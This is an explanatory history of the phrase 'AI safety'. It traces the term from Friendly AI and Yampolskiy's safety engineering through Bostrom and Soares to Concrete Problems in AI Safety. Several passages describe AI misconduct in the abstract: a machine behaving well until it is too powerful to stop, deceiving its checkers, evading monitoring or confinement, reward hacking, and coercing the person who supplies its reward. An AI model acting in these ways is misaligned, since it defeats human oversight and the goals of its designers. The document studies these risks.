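# The Broadening and Dilution of the Term "AI Safety"

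## What the dispute over the phrase "AI safety" is about

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Researchers use the phrase for a field of study, companies for a department, and governments for a policy goal, and they disagree about which harms it covers. Some reserve it for the danger that a very capable system could wipe out humanity or take control of its future. Others include car crashes, racial bias in lending, chatbots that distress their users, and generated images that embarrass the company that made the software.

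The disagreement mattered little while few people used the phrase. Nerlich's *AI safety* (2024) searched a database of English-language news and found that use of the phrase rose sharply soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of 2022. When Nerlich looked for a definition, she found many "AI safeties", in trains, medicine, finance and social care. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for an international meeting at Bletchley Park, had already noted that the term had no universally agreed definition. It proposed one broad enough to cover almost any harm from AI, but limited the meeting to two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control.

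By the following spring people were arguing about the phrase in the press. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety work had always been broad and that some people now wanted to narrow it. The choice of definition has practical effects. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a model could pass as safe under SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and still fall short of the Blueprint, because the two rest on very different ideas of safety.

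### Four terms

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A permanent collapse would qualify even without extinction. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them. One of his examples of an existential risk is a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating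 device, killing the person who asked.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, which need not threaten the whole species. There is no natural threshold for "very large", so lawmakers have had to choose one. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, summarised the list in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that a system commits autonomously; and a system's evasion of its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack of this kind that killed 60 people would therefore count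 as catastrophic under the California act, although it would be classed as local on Bostrom's grid.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. It overlaps with safety, but an aligned system can still be dangerous. For example, a chatbot that always obeyed its users would give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked. A misaligned system, meanwhile, might cause only minor harm, such as booking the wrong train. AI ethics is research on fairness, rights, accountability and the social harms of AI. Albergotti reported that, until recently, people who studied algorithmic bias and surveillance saw their field as separate from that of the small group who talked about AI safety. A large part of the dispute is about whether one name should now cover both groups.

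### Six meanings and seven cases

In its narrow, or catastrophic, sense, "AI safety" means preventing existential or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Machine-learning researchers who speak of accidents mean preventing unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor system design. Engineers who assess aircraft or nuclear plants mean freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Scholars of social harms mean protection from discrimination, surveillance and damage to rights or democracy. Companies that run chatbots often mean rules about what the chatbot may say, intended to keep it from hurting users or helping them hurt others. Some uses of the phrase come close to brand safety, an advertising term for keeping a company's name away from embarrassing content.

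Definitions like these look more alike on paper than they turn out to be in use. Seven cases pull them apart:

1. A superhuman system escapes human control.
2. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian.
3. A model denies loans by race.
4. A chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide.
5. A chatbot gives a user a working weapon recipe.
6. A chatbot swears at a customer.
7. An advertisement appears beside hateful chatbot output.

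The cases differ in the number of victims, from all of humanity to one irritated customer, and in the kind of harm. The pedestrian and the teenager may both die, but the car does its damage physically and the chatbot through words, which matters a good deal to anyone whose idea of safety comes from machinery. The loan applicants lose money and equal treatment but are not physically hurt. In the advertising case, the victim is a company. Intention varies too. The weapon recipe harms nobody until a person acts on it, and the loan model may work exactly as the bank designed it, so "accident" is an odd word for what it does. Yudkowsky wants separate names for the escaped system and the loan model, while Nelson would keep them under one.

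### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam, of the University of Melbourne, proposed that concepts of harm had been widening for decades, a process he called concept creep. A concept creeps horizontally when people extend it to new kinds of cases and vertically when they extend it to milder ones (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021, *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*).

Bullying is one of Haslam's original examples. In the 1970s researchers used the word only for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. The word spread horizontally to adults in workplaces and to behavior online, and came to include shunning as well as intimidation. It also spread vertically, to acts that happened only once, were unintentional, or targeted someone with as much power as the aggressor or more.

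Haslam considers the results mixed. A wider word can bring relief to people whose suffering had no name. Once psychologists recognised severe gambling as an addiction, for example, new kinds of treatment became possible. A wider word may also make people over-sensitive to small harms and inclined to take serious ones lightly.

Applying Haslam's theory of concept creep to safety takes some care, because safety is a good thing and the harms are whatever threatens it. The concept therefore creeps when people demand more of a thing before calling it safe and count more things as threats. Vertical creep extends a concept only to milder cases; a concept that loses its milder cases has contracted, according to the corpus study *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* Human extinction is worse than any car crash, so it cannot have entered engineers' idea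 of safety by vertical creep. Fearnley and Habli (2025), who apply Haslam's theory to AI in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly count its inclusion as horizontal creep.

Complaints that a term has broadened are weak evidence that it has. Critics had long accused psychiatrists of loosening their criteria with each edition of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. Haslam and colleagues review a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions. It found no general loosening between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had widened.

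### Broadening and dilution

A term broadens when people use it for more kinds of things than before. Broadening may dilute the term, meaning that its earlier meaning becomes harder to convey or the work it originally named loses attention and resources. People who argue about the term "AI safety" often assume that broadening it must dilute it.

The philosopher Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, gives a test for broadening that does not require anyone to settle what a word really means. A category of problem has widened when people apply its name in more kinds of situations and others accept this as appropriate. For "AI safety", the evidence would be dated uses of the phrase, sorted by the harm each speaker had in mind, with the later uses covering more kinds of harm. Haslam and colleagues describe a similar study of about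 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, which measured how often a word occurred and, separately, how broad its meaning was. "Addiction" became more frequent, but it also became less associated with drugs and more associated with behaviours such as gaming, which word counts alone would not have shown. Nerlich's news search counts mentions, so it measures the phrase's popularity, which could grow a hundredfold without any change in meaning.

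Broadening dilutes a term only if the older meaning loses something. The obvious candidate is clarity, since a speaker may use "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction while the listener thinks of filtering swear words. Kitsik doubts that such confusion does much lasting damage, because speakers can add a qualifier or invent a new word. She also argues that a shared name doesn't blind people to differences, borrowing the example of Spanish speakers, who use one word, *dedos*, for fingers and toes but still tell them apart. On this view, a term can broaden without its older meaning losing anything. "Bullying" now covers behavior in offices, but people still understand a teacher who reports that a big boy hits a small one every day. The argument works well for conversation but seems weaker for an institute's title or a budget line, where readers can't ask what the words mean.

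Broadening a term might also make the harm it names seem less serious. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which 1,819 American participants read about marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. The prediction was that people who read the marginal examples would come to see the harm as less serious, and Kitsik reports that the results gave it some support. This is direct evidence of dilution for those three terms, but it applies only partly to AI safety. The swearing chatbot is a milder case than the escaped system, and including it might make "AI safety" sound less serious, as the experiments suggest. Racial discrimination in lending is a different kind of wrong, and few people who study it would call it marginal.

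Kitsik thinks the two sides are really fighting over attention, by which she means money, time and space as well as thought. Words such as "harassment" direct attention by stirring emotions and by calling up commitments. A university that has promised to act against sexual harassment, for example, comes under pressure to act on whatever people have come to call by that name. The same would hold for a government with an AI safety institute. Each new kind of harm included under "AI safety" has a claim on the institute's staff, and since no community can give priority to everything, older work may get less attention.

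Broadening the term "AI safety" may also increase funding for work on preventing catastrophe, if the broader term attracts money that the narrow one would not have. Suppose that total spending on AI safety grows tenfold while the share for preventing catastrophe falls by half. That work then receives five times as much money as before, despite its smaller share. A convincing case for dilution would compare the money it received with what it would have received had the term stayed narrow, which is much harder to establish than a trend. Complaints also come from more than one side. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, objected that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse, harmful content and the protection of users.

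### Which meaning came first?

Anyone who says that the phrase has lost its meaning has some earlier meaning in view, and there are three candidates.

Albergotti reported that for most of the decade before 2024, the term "AI safety" belonged to a small group who worried about catastrophic and largely theoretical dangers. If the term began as a name for preventing catastrophe, it covered escaped systems first and was extended to loan models and rude chatbots later.

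The engineers' meaning may have the better claim. Engineers had a working definition of safety long before chatbots existed, and Fearnley and Habli measure later uses against it. On this view, the pedestrian would be the original case, the loan model and the escaped system would both be additions, and Yudkowsky would be as much of an innovator as Nelson.

Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers, and later trust and safety teams, had always used a broad definition, and that the UK narrowed it when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. If she is right, nobody has stretched the term, though that leaves unexplained why so many people believe otherwise.

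These accounts rest on different kinds of evidence, so a document that supports one may not bear on the others. Early uses of the phrase "AI safety" can confirm or refute the claim about catastrophe. The engineers' claim rests on the history of the word "safety", and Nelson's on the history of a kind of work, whatever its practitioners called it at the time. Krueger's recollection in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* complicates the catastrophe-first account. Krueger, who counts himself a long-standing member of the community that fears extinction, recalls that the label was broad when his colleagues took it up around 2015, and that its breadth was meant to make their concern respectable.

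## Safety as preventing human extinction: how the label was adopted, 2011–2016

People who use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophe seldom state how dangerous a system can be and still count as safe. Yudkowsky has given one of the few explicit definitions, and by 2022 other researchers were following it. He counts an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human abilities or more, as safe if the probability that its release kills over a billion people is 50% or lower.

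This is a very low bar by ordinary standards. A machine with a 40% chance of killing all of the about eight billion people alive would pass, with an expected toll of 3.2 billion, and so would a machine certain to kill 900 million. The bar makes sense only if, as its supporters expect, humanity would otherwise build a misaligned AGI with something like today's methods and die out. Yudkowsky thinks that nearly all the difficulty lies in bringing the probability of total extinction below certainty, and that anyone whose AGI leaves survivors has solved the problem.

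Supporters also think that a team that got the risk down to 50% could reduce it much further without great trouble. They compare the task to building a randomised computation that is right slightly more often than wrong. If it is right 51% of the time, an operator can run it about 13,500 times, take the majority answer, and be wrong less than 1% of the time. The comparison is loose, because majority voting needs many independent trials and the first team to deploy a superhuman machine may get only one. The argument rests on an untested guess, which may be right, that any method good enough to halve the danger would reflect real understanding of the machine, and that this understanding would be enough to lower the danger much further.

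The definition also requires the machine to be useful, meaning strong enough to end the period in which somebody else could build a deadly one. Without this condition, a developer could meet the definition by building a spam filter, which will not kill a billion people, or perhaps a very weak AGI.

Of the seven test cases, only the escaped superhuman system clearly falls under this definition. The weapon recipe might, if the weapon were a pathogen capable of killing a billion people, since deaths count whether the machine or its user causes them. The definition excludes the pedestrian, the teenager, the loan applicants and the 60 victims of the cyberattack, which would count as catastrophic in California.

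Some people who hold this narrowest meaning dislike the word "safety". They complain that outsiders hear it as a promise never to take risks, or as praise for a machine that does nothing. Like engineers, these researchers don't treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else. They want humanity to eventually build superintelligent machines and gain enormously from them, so avoiding mass death is only part of the goal. Several prefer "alignment", and some would give up "AI safety" if the term led researchers to solve the easy problem instead of the hard one.

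### Friendly AI

For its first decade, the organisation most concerned with this danger described its work as building "Friendly" AI, not as "AI safety". Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the stated purpose of creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly" as its technical term and "safe" as one adjective among several, asking whether a humanlike or superhuman mind would be benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile.

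The vocabulary was already loose, though. In a 2003 email exchange preserved in Yudkowsky's *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, the critic Bill Hibbard accused the institute of ignoring the role of politics in "creating safe AI". By the end of the decade the institute itself had begun to use "safety" more freely. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) still presented Friendly AI as the institute's main approach, but listed early research on "AI safety technologies" among the institute's achievements.

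The danger they described was that a superintelligent machine with almost any goal, even without rebellion or malice, could find other uses for the energy and materials people need to survive. Such a machine might also behave well until it was too powerful to stop, because being destroyed would prevent it from reaching its goal. A developer could therefore watch a system behave perfectly for years and learn very little about whether it was safe.

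### Yampolskiy's new field

In 2011, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a paper at a conference in Thessaloniki that proposed making AI safety a science. The printed version, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy 2013), opens with an attack on machine ethics, the study of how to enable machines to make moral decisions. Yampolskiy complained that most papers in that field argued over which morality to install, such as Kantian or utilitarian. He argued that no choice could satisfy everyone, because moral norms differ between societies, and that a machine that matched human moral performance would also do immoral things. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", and he called the field that would build them AI Safety Engineering.

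Much of the paper concerns confinement, the problem of keeping a machine in a closed environment where it cannot exchange information with the outside without permission. Yampolskiy suggested asking it only "safe questions", which humans could answer without the machine. For example, a scientist might have two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and no idea which is better. She could ask the machine which to try first. Bad advice would delay the cure by three years, but she would run the same risk if she chose without the machine. The answer also fits into a single bit, which leaves the machine almost no room to hide a message.

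Confinement would not help with a machine that could redesign itself, and Yampolskiy made the safety of such machines the field's grand challenge. Each generation of the machine should produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check, even after thousands of rounds of self-improvement. He conceded that some people thought this impossible. A single bug would void the guarantee, and a hardware fault could introduce one after the design was complete.

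He went further and called AGI research unethical. He wanted review boards, like those that vet medical experiments, to screen proposals and to restrict or ban any that might lead to uncontrolled general intelligence, with an exception for work on safety measures. He wrote that programs that sort mail or check spelling were certainly ethical and posed no threat to humanity's existence. The lending model in the third test case is similarly limited, so his review board would have approved it.

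The paper thus opposed "safety" to "ethics" more than a decade before the two camps argued in the press over the phrase "AI safety". Yampolskiy later told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) that machine ethics aimed to build an artificial ethicist. He particularly disliked the idea of such a machine deciding who lives and who dies. He was criticizing philosophers who wanted machines to hold moral views, and said little about the people who now study bias and accountability.

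His conception of safety soon changed. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, again announced AI Safety Engineering as a new field but gave it a harder task. The Thessaloniki paper had quoted with approval the economist Robin Hanson's view that people need robots to share their laws more than their values. Yampolskiy and Fox quoted Hanson again but rejected his extension of this view to vastly superhuman machines. Law works on people because the state can catch and punish them, and because they gain from cooperation. A machine far more powerful than the state could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything humans had to trade.

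They then considered the other reasons for hope. A machine could show its source code to prove its good intentions, but if it was better at deceiving than humans were at checking, it would only appear benevolent. Greater intelligence might bring better morals, but mathematical models of ideal intelligence work with any goal. A machine given a single good goal, such as happiness, might electrically stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. It would need the whole complicated range of human values, and it would have to keep them while it rewrote itself. They treated confinement as a stopgap. By 2013, "AI safety engineering" meant roughly what researchers now call alignment.

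### Did Yampolskiy coin the phrase?

Several institutions credit him with coining the term. The University of Louisville wrote in *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) that he "literally coined" "AI safety". The Lifeboat Foundation (2025), which gave him an award that year, dated the term to the Thessaloniki paper.

The paper itself is the best evidence against the claim. Immediately after naming his new field, Yampolskiy mentions a common theme "in AI safety research", as if his readers knew that such research existed. In his conclusion, he suggests that advocacy by the Singularity Institute may have helped bring "the topic of AI safety" into mainstream publications. His source is the institute's own overview, which lists "AI safety technologies" among its achievements.

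The phrase was probably in the original overview, although MIRI edited the surviving copies after 2010 to add its new name. It appears in both the PDF and MIRI's web version, and the web version cites pages that its writers consulted in January 2010.

Engineers had been working on the subject for much longer. *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990), an editorial by the British medical AI researcher John Fox (not Yampolskiy's co-author of the same surname), discussed the use of decision-support software in medicine and industrial process control, where a wrong answer can be critical. In the early 1990s he set up the RED (Rigorously Engineered Decisions) project to work out how to design software agents that people could trust with decisions at least as much as they would trust a competent human. His book with Subrata Das, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*, came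 out in July 2000. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) recommended it to colleagues as a book about the risks of AI as well as its benefits. Also in 2000, engineers on a University of York mailing list discussed what to tell clients who wanted neural networks in safety-critical products, and one consultant's standard advice was not to use them.

None of those titles contains the exact phrase "AI safety", so they don't show that Fox used it first. They do show that he had the idea, though his concern was patients, not extinction. The Singularity Institute was using the phrase by about 2010 in connection with extinction. Yampolskiy has a good claim to the longer name "AI Safety Engineering", which he presented as new and tried to turn into an academic discipline, but not to the shorter one. The earliest uses of the exact phrase fit Albergotti's report that the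 term once belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe, although the engineers' work on the problem is older.

MIRI also used the term for work on medical software. In its interview *John Fox on AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser began by saying that Fox, a medical researcher, had spent many years on "AI safety issues". Fox replied that the problems of autonomous software in hospitals were beginning to resemble those that worried people who feared superintelligence, and that each side could learn from the other. He had once assumed that AI researchers would accept a duty of care like that of drug companies. He now called this naive because commercial suppliers put customers first, and said AI would probably need regulation as medicines do.

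### From *Superintelligence* to the open letter

MIRI soon distinguished its own concern from Fox's. In August, MIRI (2014) gave reasons to doubt that the safety problems of AGI were merely an extension of those of "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. By adding "AGI" to "safety", MIRI showed that it already expected readers to take "safety" alone more broadly.

In the same year, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the fullest statement of the catastrophic concern. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells an argument that shows why he thought a modest goal would not make a machine safe. Someone asks a superintelligent machine to make one million paperclips and then shut down. The machine makes them, but it can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, since its hardware might have failed. Each recount makes it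 slightly more confident, so it keeps counting and has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. Bostrom held that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence would make the machine better at counting without giving it a reason to stop.

The argument assumes that such a machine would try to maximise the expected achievement of its goal. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, don't obviously do this, and that it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. They also write that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, that it drew a good deal of press, and that the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

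The Future of Life Institute, which had begun work in 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams. The letter does not mention extinction. The research agenda attached to it covers legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the control of superintelligent machines, so a researcher who thought the last of these was nonsense could still sign. The agenda includes both the first and second test cases.

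Not every funder adopted the word "safety". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* covered both the use of AI as a weapon or tool of social control and the danger of a very powerful agent with the wrong values. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, recommended a book, evidently Bostrom's, as the most detailed argument for one of these risks, but did not endorse everything in the book. According to Timelines Wiki, the foundation made the area a priority in 2016.

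### Soares and the Moon rocket

By the end of 2015 the phrase covered enough kinds of work that Soares, at MIRI, felt the need to sort them. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (Soares 2016), which MIRI first posted in December 2015, divides the research that people "might" think of as AI safety by analogy with an imaginary space programme, in which people who have learned to fly before developing calculus or a proper understanding of how planets move want to land on the Moon.

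Some aerospace engineers are responsible for keeping the crew alive. They choose materials that can survive the launch with a margin to spare, and they build escape and life-support systems. Soares called this work safety engineering. In AI, it includes making software easier for humans to inspect, ensuring that it fails gracefully, and designing warning systems for operators. He thought it was inseparable from building the system, and compared this to aerospace firms, which do not leave safety to a committee of ethicists.

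Target selection for AI, like choosing where on the Moon to land, is a job for others. It means asking what people should use a very powerful system for, which is largely a question for moral philosophers and psychologists.

In Soares's rocket analogy, alignment theory is the study of how to reach the chosen spot on the Moon. Pointing the rocket's nose at the Moon does not work, because the Moon moves and gravity bends the path. The first theorists might ask at what speed and angle a cannonball would have to leave the Earth to enter a stable orbit, if the Earth were a perfect sphere with no air. Soares argued that people who can't answer this easy version should not attempt the real flight, even though nobody plans to fire astronauts from a cannon. MIRI worked on similarly simplified problems. As a comparable test, he asked whether anyone with an immensely powerful computer, a factory and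 plenty of money could write a program that reliably made as much diamond as possible. The choice of diamond was arbitrary, since a program that reliably pursued any simple goal would show that most of the aiming problem was solved.

Soares admitted that such work did not look like safety. MIRI studied, for example, how a reasoner should handle mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to work out, and a machine that was bad at this would seem more useless than dangerous. He answered with a spaceflight analogy in which planners without calculus draw a path that seems to lead to the Moon but doesn't, even though the pilot's arithmetic is sound. He also recognised strategy research as safety work, since a country in a space race needs diplomats and game theorists to keep the race from ending in nuclear war.

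In Soares's scheme, safety engineers would handle the pedestrian in the second test case, and alignment theorists would mainly handle the escaped system. The loan model is harder to place. If it does exactly what the bank wants, its fault is in the target, but Soares's discussion of targets concerned the purposes of superintelligence and did not mention discrimination. In a footnote, he added that Yampolskiy used "AI safety engineering" differently, to include theoretical work that MIRI would call alignment. Four years after Yampolskiy gave that name to the whole effort to prevent extinction, Soares used it for the part closest to ordinary reliability.

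### Was the breadth deliberate?

David Krueger recalled in 2026 that people adopted the label around 2015 in an attempt to gain respectability. He says its meaning was widened to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and his example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning. He thinks the effort partly succeeded but had a drawback. When he joined the UK's AI Safety Institute as a founding research director, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher. Krueger had helped promote the second term in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), and he says people popularised it to fight the dilution that had seemed useful a few years earlier.

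Krueger's date is a little late, since the Singularity Institute, Yampolskiy and MIRI had all used "AI safety" or something close to it before 2015. He may mean the point at which the phrase became the community's usual name for its work, which is harder to date from a handful of documents. His claim about the term's breadth is better supported. The letter's research agenda and Soares's essay both grouped ordinary engineering with the control of superintelligence, and Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis, written much closer to the events, described "alignment" as more specific to existential risk than "AI safety".

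The motive is harder to confirm. Yampolskiy certainly wanted respectability for the subject in 2011. He lamented that it had belonged to science-fiction writers and philosophers for decades, and he called for specialised journals and conferences to make it a mainstream scientific topic. But he hoped to win acceptance through proofs and experiments by computer scientists, and he excluded everyday AI from his definition of the danger. Soares, writing in the year Krueger names, welcomed the growing attention to safety of every kind, then argued that alignment was still short of researchers. He seems to have been trying to keep alignment visible within a large category rather than to have enlarged the category to protect it.

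People seldom write such a tactic down, especially in a letter meant to attract sceptical signatories, so the lack of a written admission proves little. Krueger was a member of the community and offers the motive as his own view of what happened. Much of the breadth also has a simpler explanation. "Friendly" was the institute's own technical term, defined by Yudkowsky, but "safe" was already used by others, including Fox and the engineers on the York mailing list. Anyone who adopted it would be understood to mean hospitals and cars as well.

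## Safety as preventing accidents in machine learning

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which gave "AI safety" a meaning that did not depend on any view about human extinction. The paper was about accidents in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program works out its own rules from examples or by trial and error. It defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise from poor design of an AI system, and noted that public discussions often called efforts to reduce this risk "AI safety".

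In a typical accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only a vague one, and the finished system does something harmful that the designer did not expect. Poor design can mean giving the system the wrong goal, taking too little care over how it learns, or making some other mistake in building it. The definition sets no minimum amount of harm.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrated the risk with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives numerical rewards for some of them, and learns to repeat those that earn the most. Its designers can write a bad reward, which leads to side effects or reward hacking. They can have a good measure of success that takes too many resources to apply often (scalable oversight). Or they can get the reward right but train the robot badly, so that it does harm while learning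 (safe exploration) or in conditions it has never seen (distributional shift).

A side effect is damage to something the reward leaves out. If the robot earns points only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in the way. The designer could subtract points for the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. If the designer penalized every change, the robot would also try to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding something heavy.

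Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the job. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. One rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally rises with the amount of cleaning done, can pour the bleach down the drain. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also describes a real case, in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by keeping the best of each generation, to produce a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

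The owner of the office might want a result that would satisfy someone who spent several hours inspecting it. Nobody can inspect for hours after every practice run, so the designer relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these make side effects and reward hacking worse. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a small amount of careful checking. As a simple experiment, Amodei and colleagues proposed showing a system its reward on a random 10% of its attempts, to see whether it could learn nearly as well as one that saw its reward every time. On harder tasks, the system would have to learn which quick checks predict the result of a careful inspection, and when they stop doing so.

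When a system learns by trial and error, some of the actions it tries can be disastrous. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers often guard against this with fixed rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when there are few dangers and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

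Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A robot trained to clean factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. The system may also give no sign that anything is wrong. Speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones and often assign high confidence to their mistakes.

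One remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. Suppose night scenes make up 10% of a self-driving car's training images but 50% of what it encounters on the road. Each night image should then count five times, and each daytime image a little over half (50 ÷ 90). This calculation assumes that the correct response to an image is the same in training and on the road, which the designers have no way to test, and it does not help with scenes missing from the training data.

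### Sorting by cause

By this definition, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian and a superhuman machine that escapes its makers can be the same kind of accident. The car might fail to recognise a person because its training included too few night scenes, and the machine might have a badly written goal. Amodei and colleagues mentioned superintelligent agents with the wrong objective as an extreme scenario from the public discussion of accidents. Yudkowsky's definition of a safe AGI, which depends on whether a billion people die, would not group these two cases.

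The definition gives some strange results for the other cases. The swearing chatbot probably counts, since Amodei and colleagues describe a language model that produces offensive text while confidently treating it as acceptable. The chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide counts too, provided its makers did not intend this. The weapon recipe mostly falls outside, because the person who asks for it means to do harm, and Amodei and colleagues list such abuse as a separate but related topic. The advertisement beside hateful output might count as a very small accident, since they include advertising among their examples of reward hacking but thought developers could usually catch an obviously faulty ad-placement system at the cost of some temporary revenue.

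Amodei and colleagues listed discrimination as a related topic and strongly supported work on it, but they left it out, saying only that they were discussing a different class of problem. Yet a model that denies loans by race because it learned from badly chosen data closely fits their definition of an accident, since its behaviour is harmful, unintended and the result of a design fault. If the bank wanted the model to discriminate, the same harm to applicants would not count as an accident. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe later objected, from a perspective closer to engineering, that a technical account of accidents misses much of what goes wrong around a deployed system.

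### Long-term risk in the 2016 paper

Amodei and colleagues thought AI was likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial. They preferred to discuss accidents without extreme scenarios, which they thought could lead to needless speculation. Olah announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he complained that most earlier discussion had been very hypothetical but also called the paper's five problems long-term research questions. In the paper, Amodei and colleagues concluded that small accidents were a concrete threat and could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. They found the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge, but thought it prudent to develop an approach to safety that would stay relevant as systems became more powerful.

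Some of the technical passages come close to the concern about catastrophe. If a person's judgement supplies the reward, a system with a broad enough range of actions has an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get a higher reward. Once it has found an easy way to get a high reward, it will not be inclined to stop.

The authors also had ties to people who worried about extinction. Paul Christiano, one of the six, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference. Krueger, who later cited the paper as an example of the term's broadening, was among those they thanked for detailed feedback.

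Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that AI researchers at four White House symposia that summer had often insisted that talks deal only with short-term issues. In the same interview, for the Future of Life Institute, Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, said he had seen this split between short-term and long-term concerns in many conversations about AI. Since so many people cared more about short-term questions, he thought it fair to ask how those with longer-term worries could get anything done. One possible answer was a list of problems that both groups could work on.

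### Putting scale back in

Jacob Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) divided the subject by the scale of the harm. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student and a year later a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, asked whether AI deserved as much care as a bridge, and whether it deserved more. He thought that it deserved at least as much and was not getting it. Researchers could not easily see how a model reached its answers or predict when it would fail. One program that identified names in text was right 92% of the time on one collection and 58% on another that looked similar.

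Steinhardt considered extra precautions only for risks that could materially affect a large fraction of the world's population. He wrote that an AI that harmed a few people would be a legal liability but perhaps not a reason for a major effort. By this test, the pedestrian case needs only ordinary engineering, while the escaped system needs what he called extraordinary engineering. His list of large risks also included cyberattacks by small groups and a sudden rise in unemployment, which can both happen without an accident.

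Steinhardt and John Schulman, another of the six, returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines ML safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks." Long-tail risks come from events that are individually rare but so varied that some of them will happen. For example, a self-driving car must stop at a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but not at one on somebody's shirt or one a traffic officer is holding upside down.

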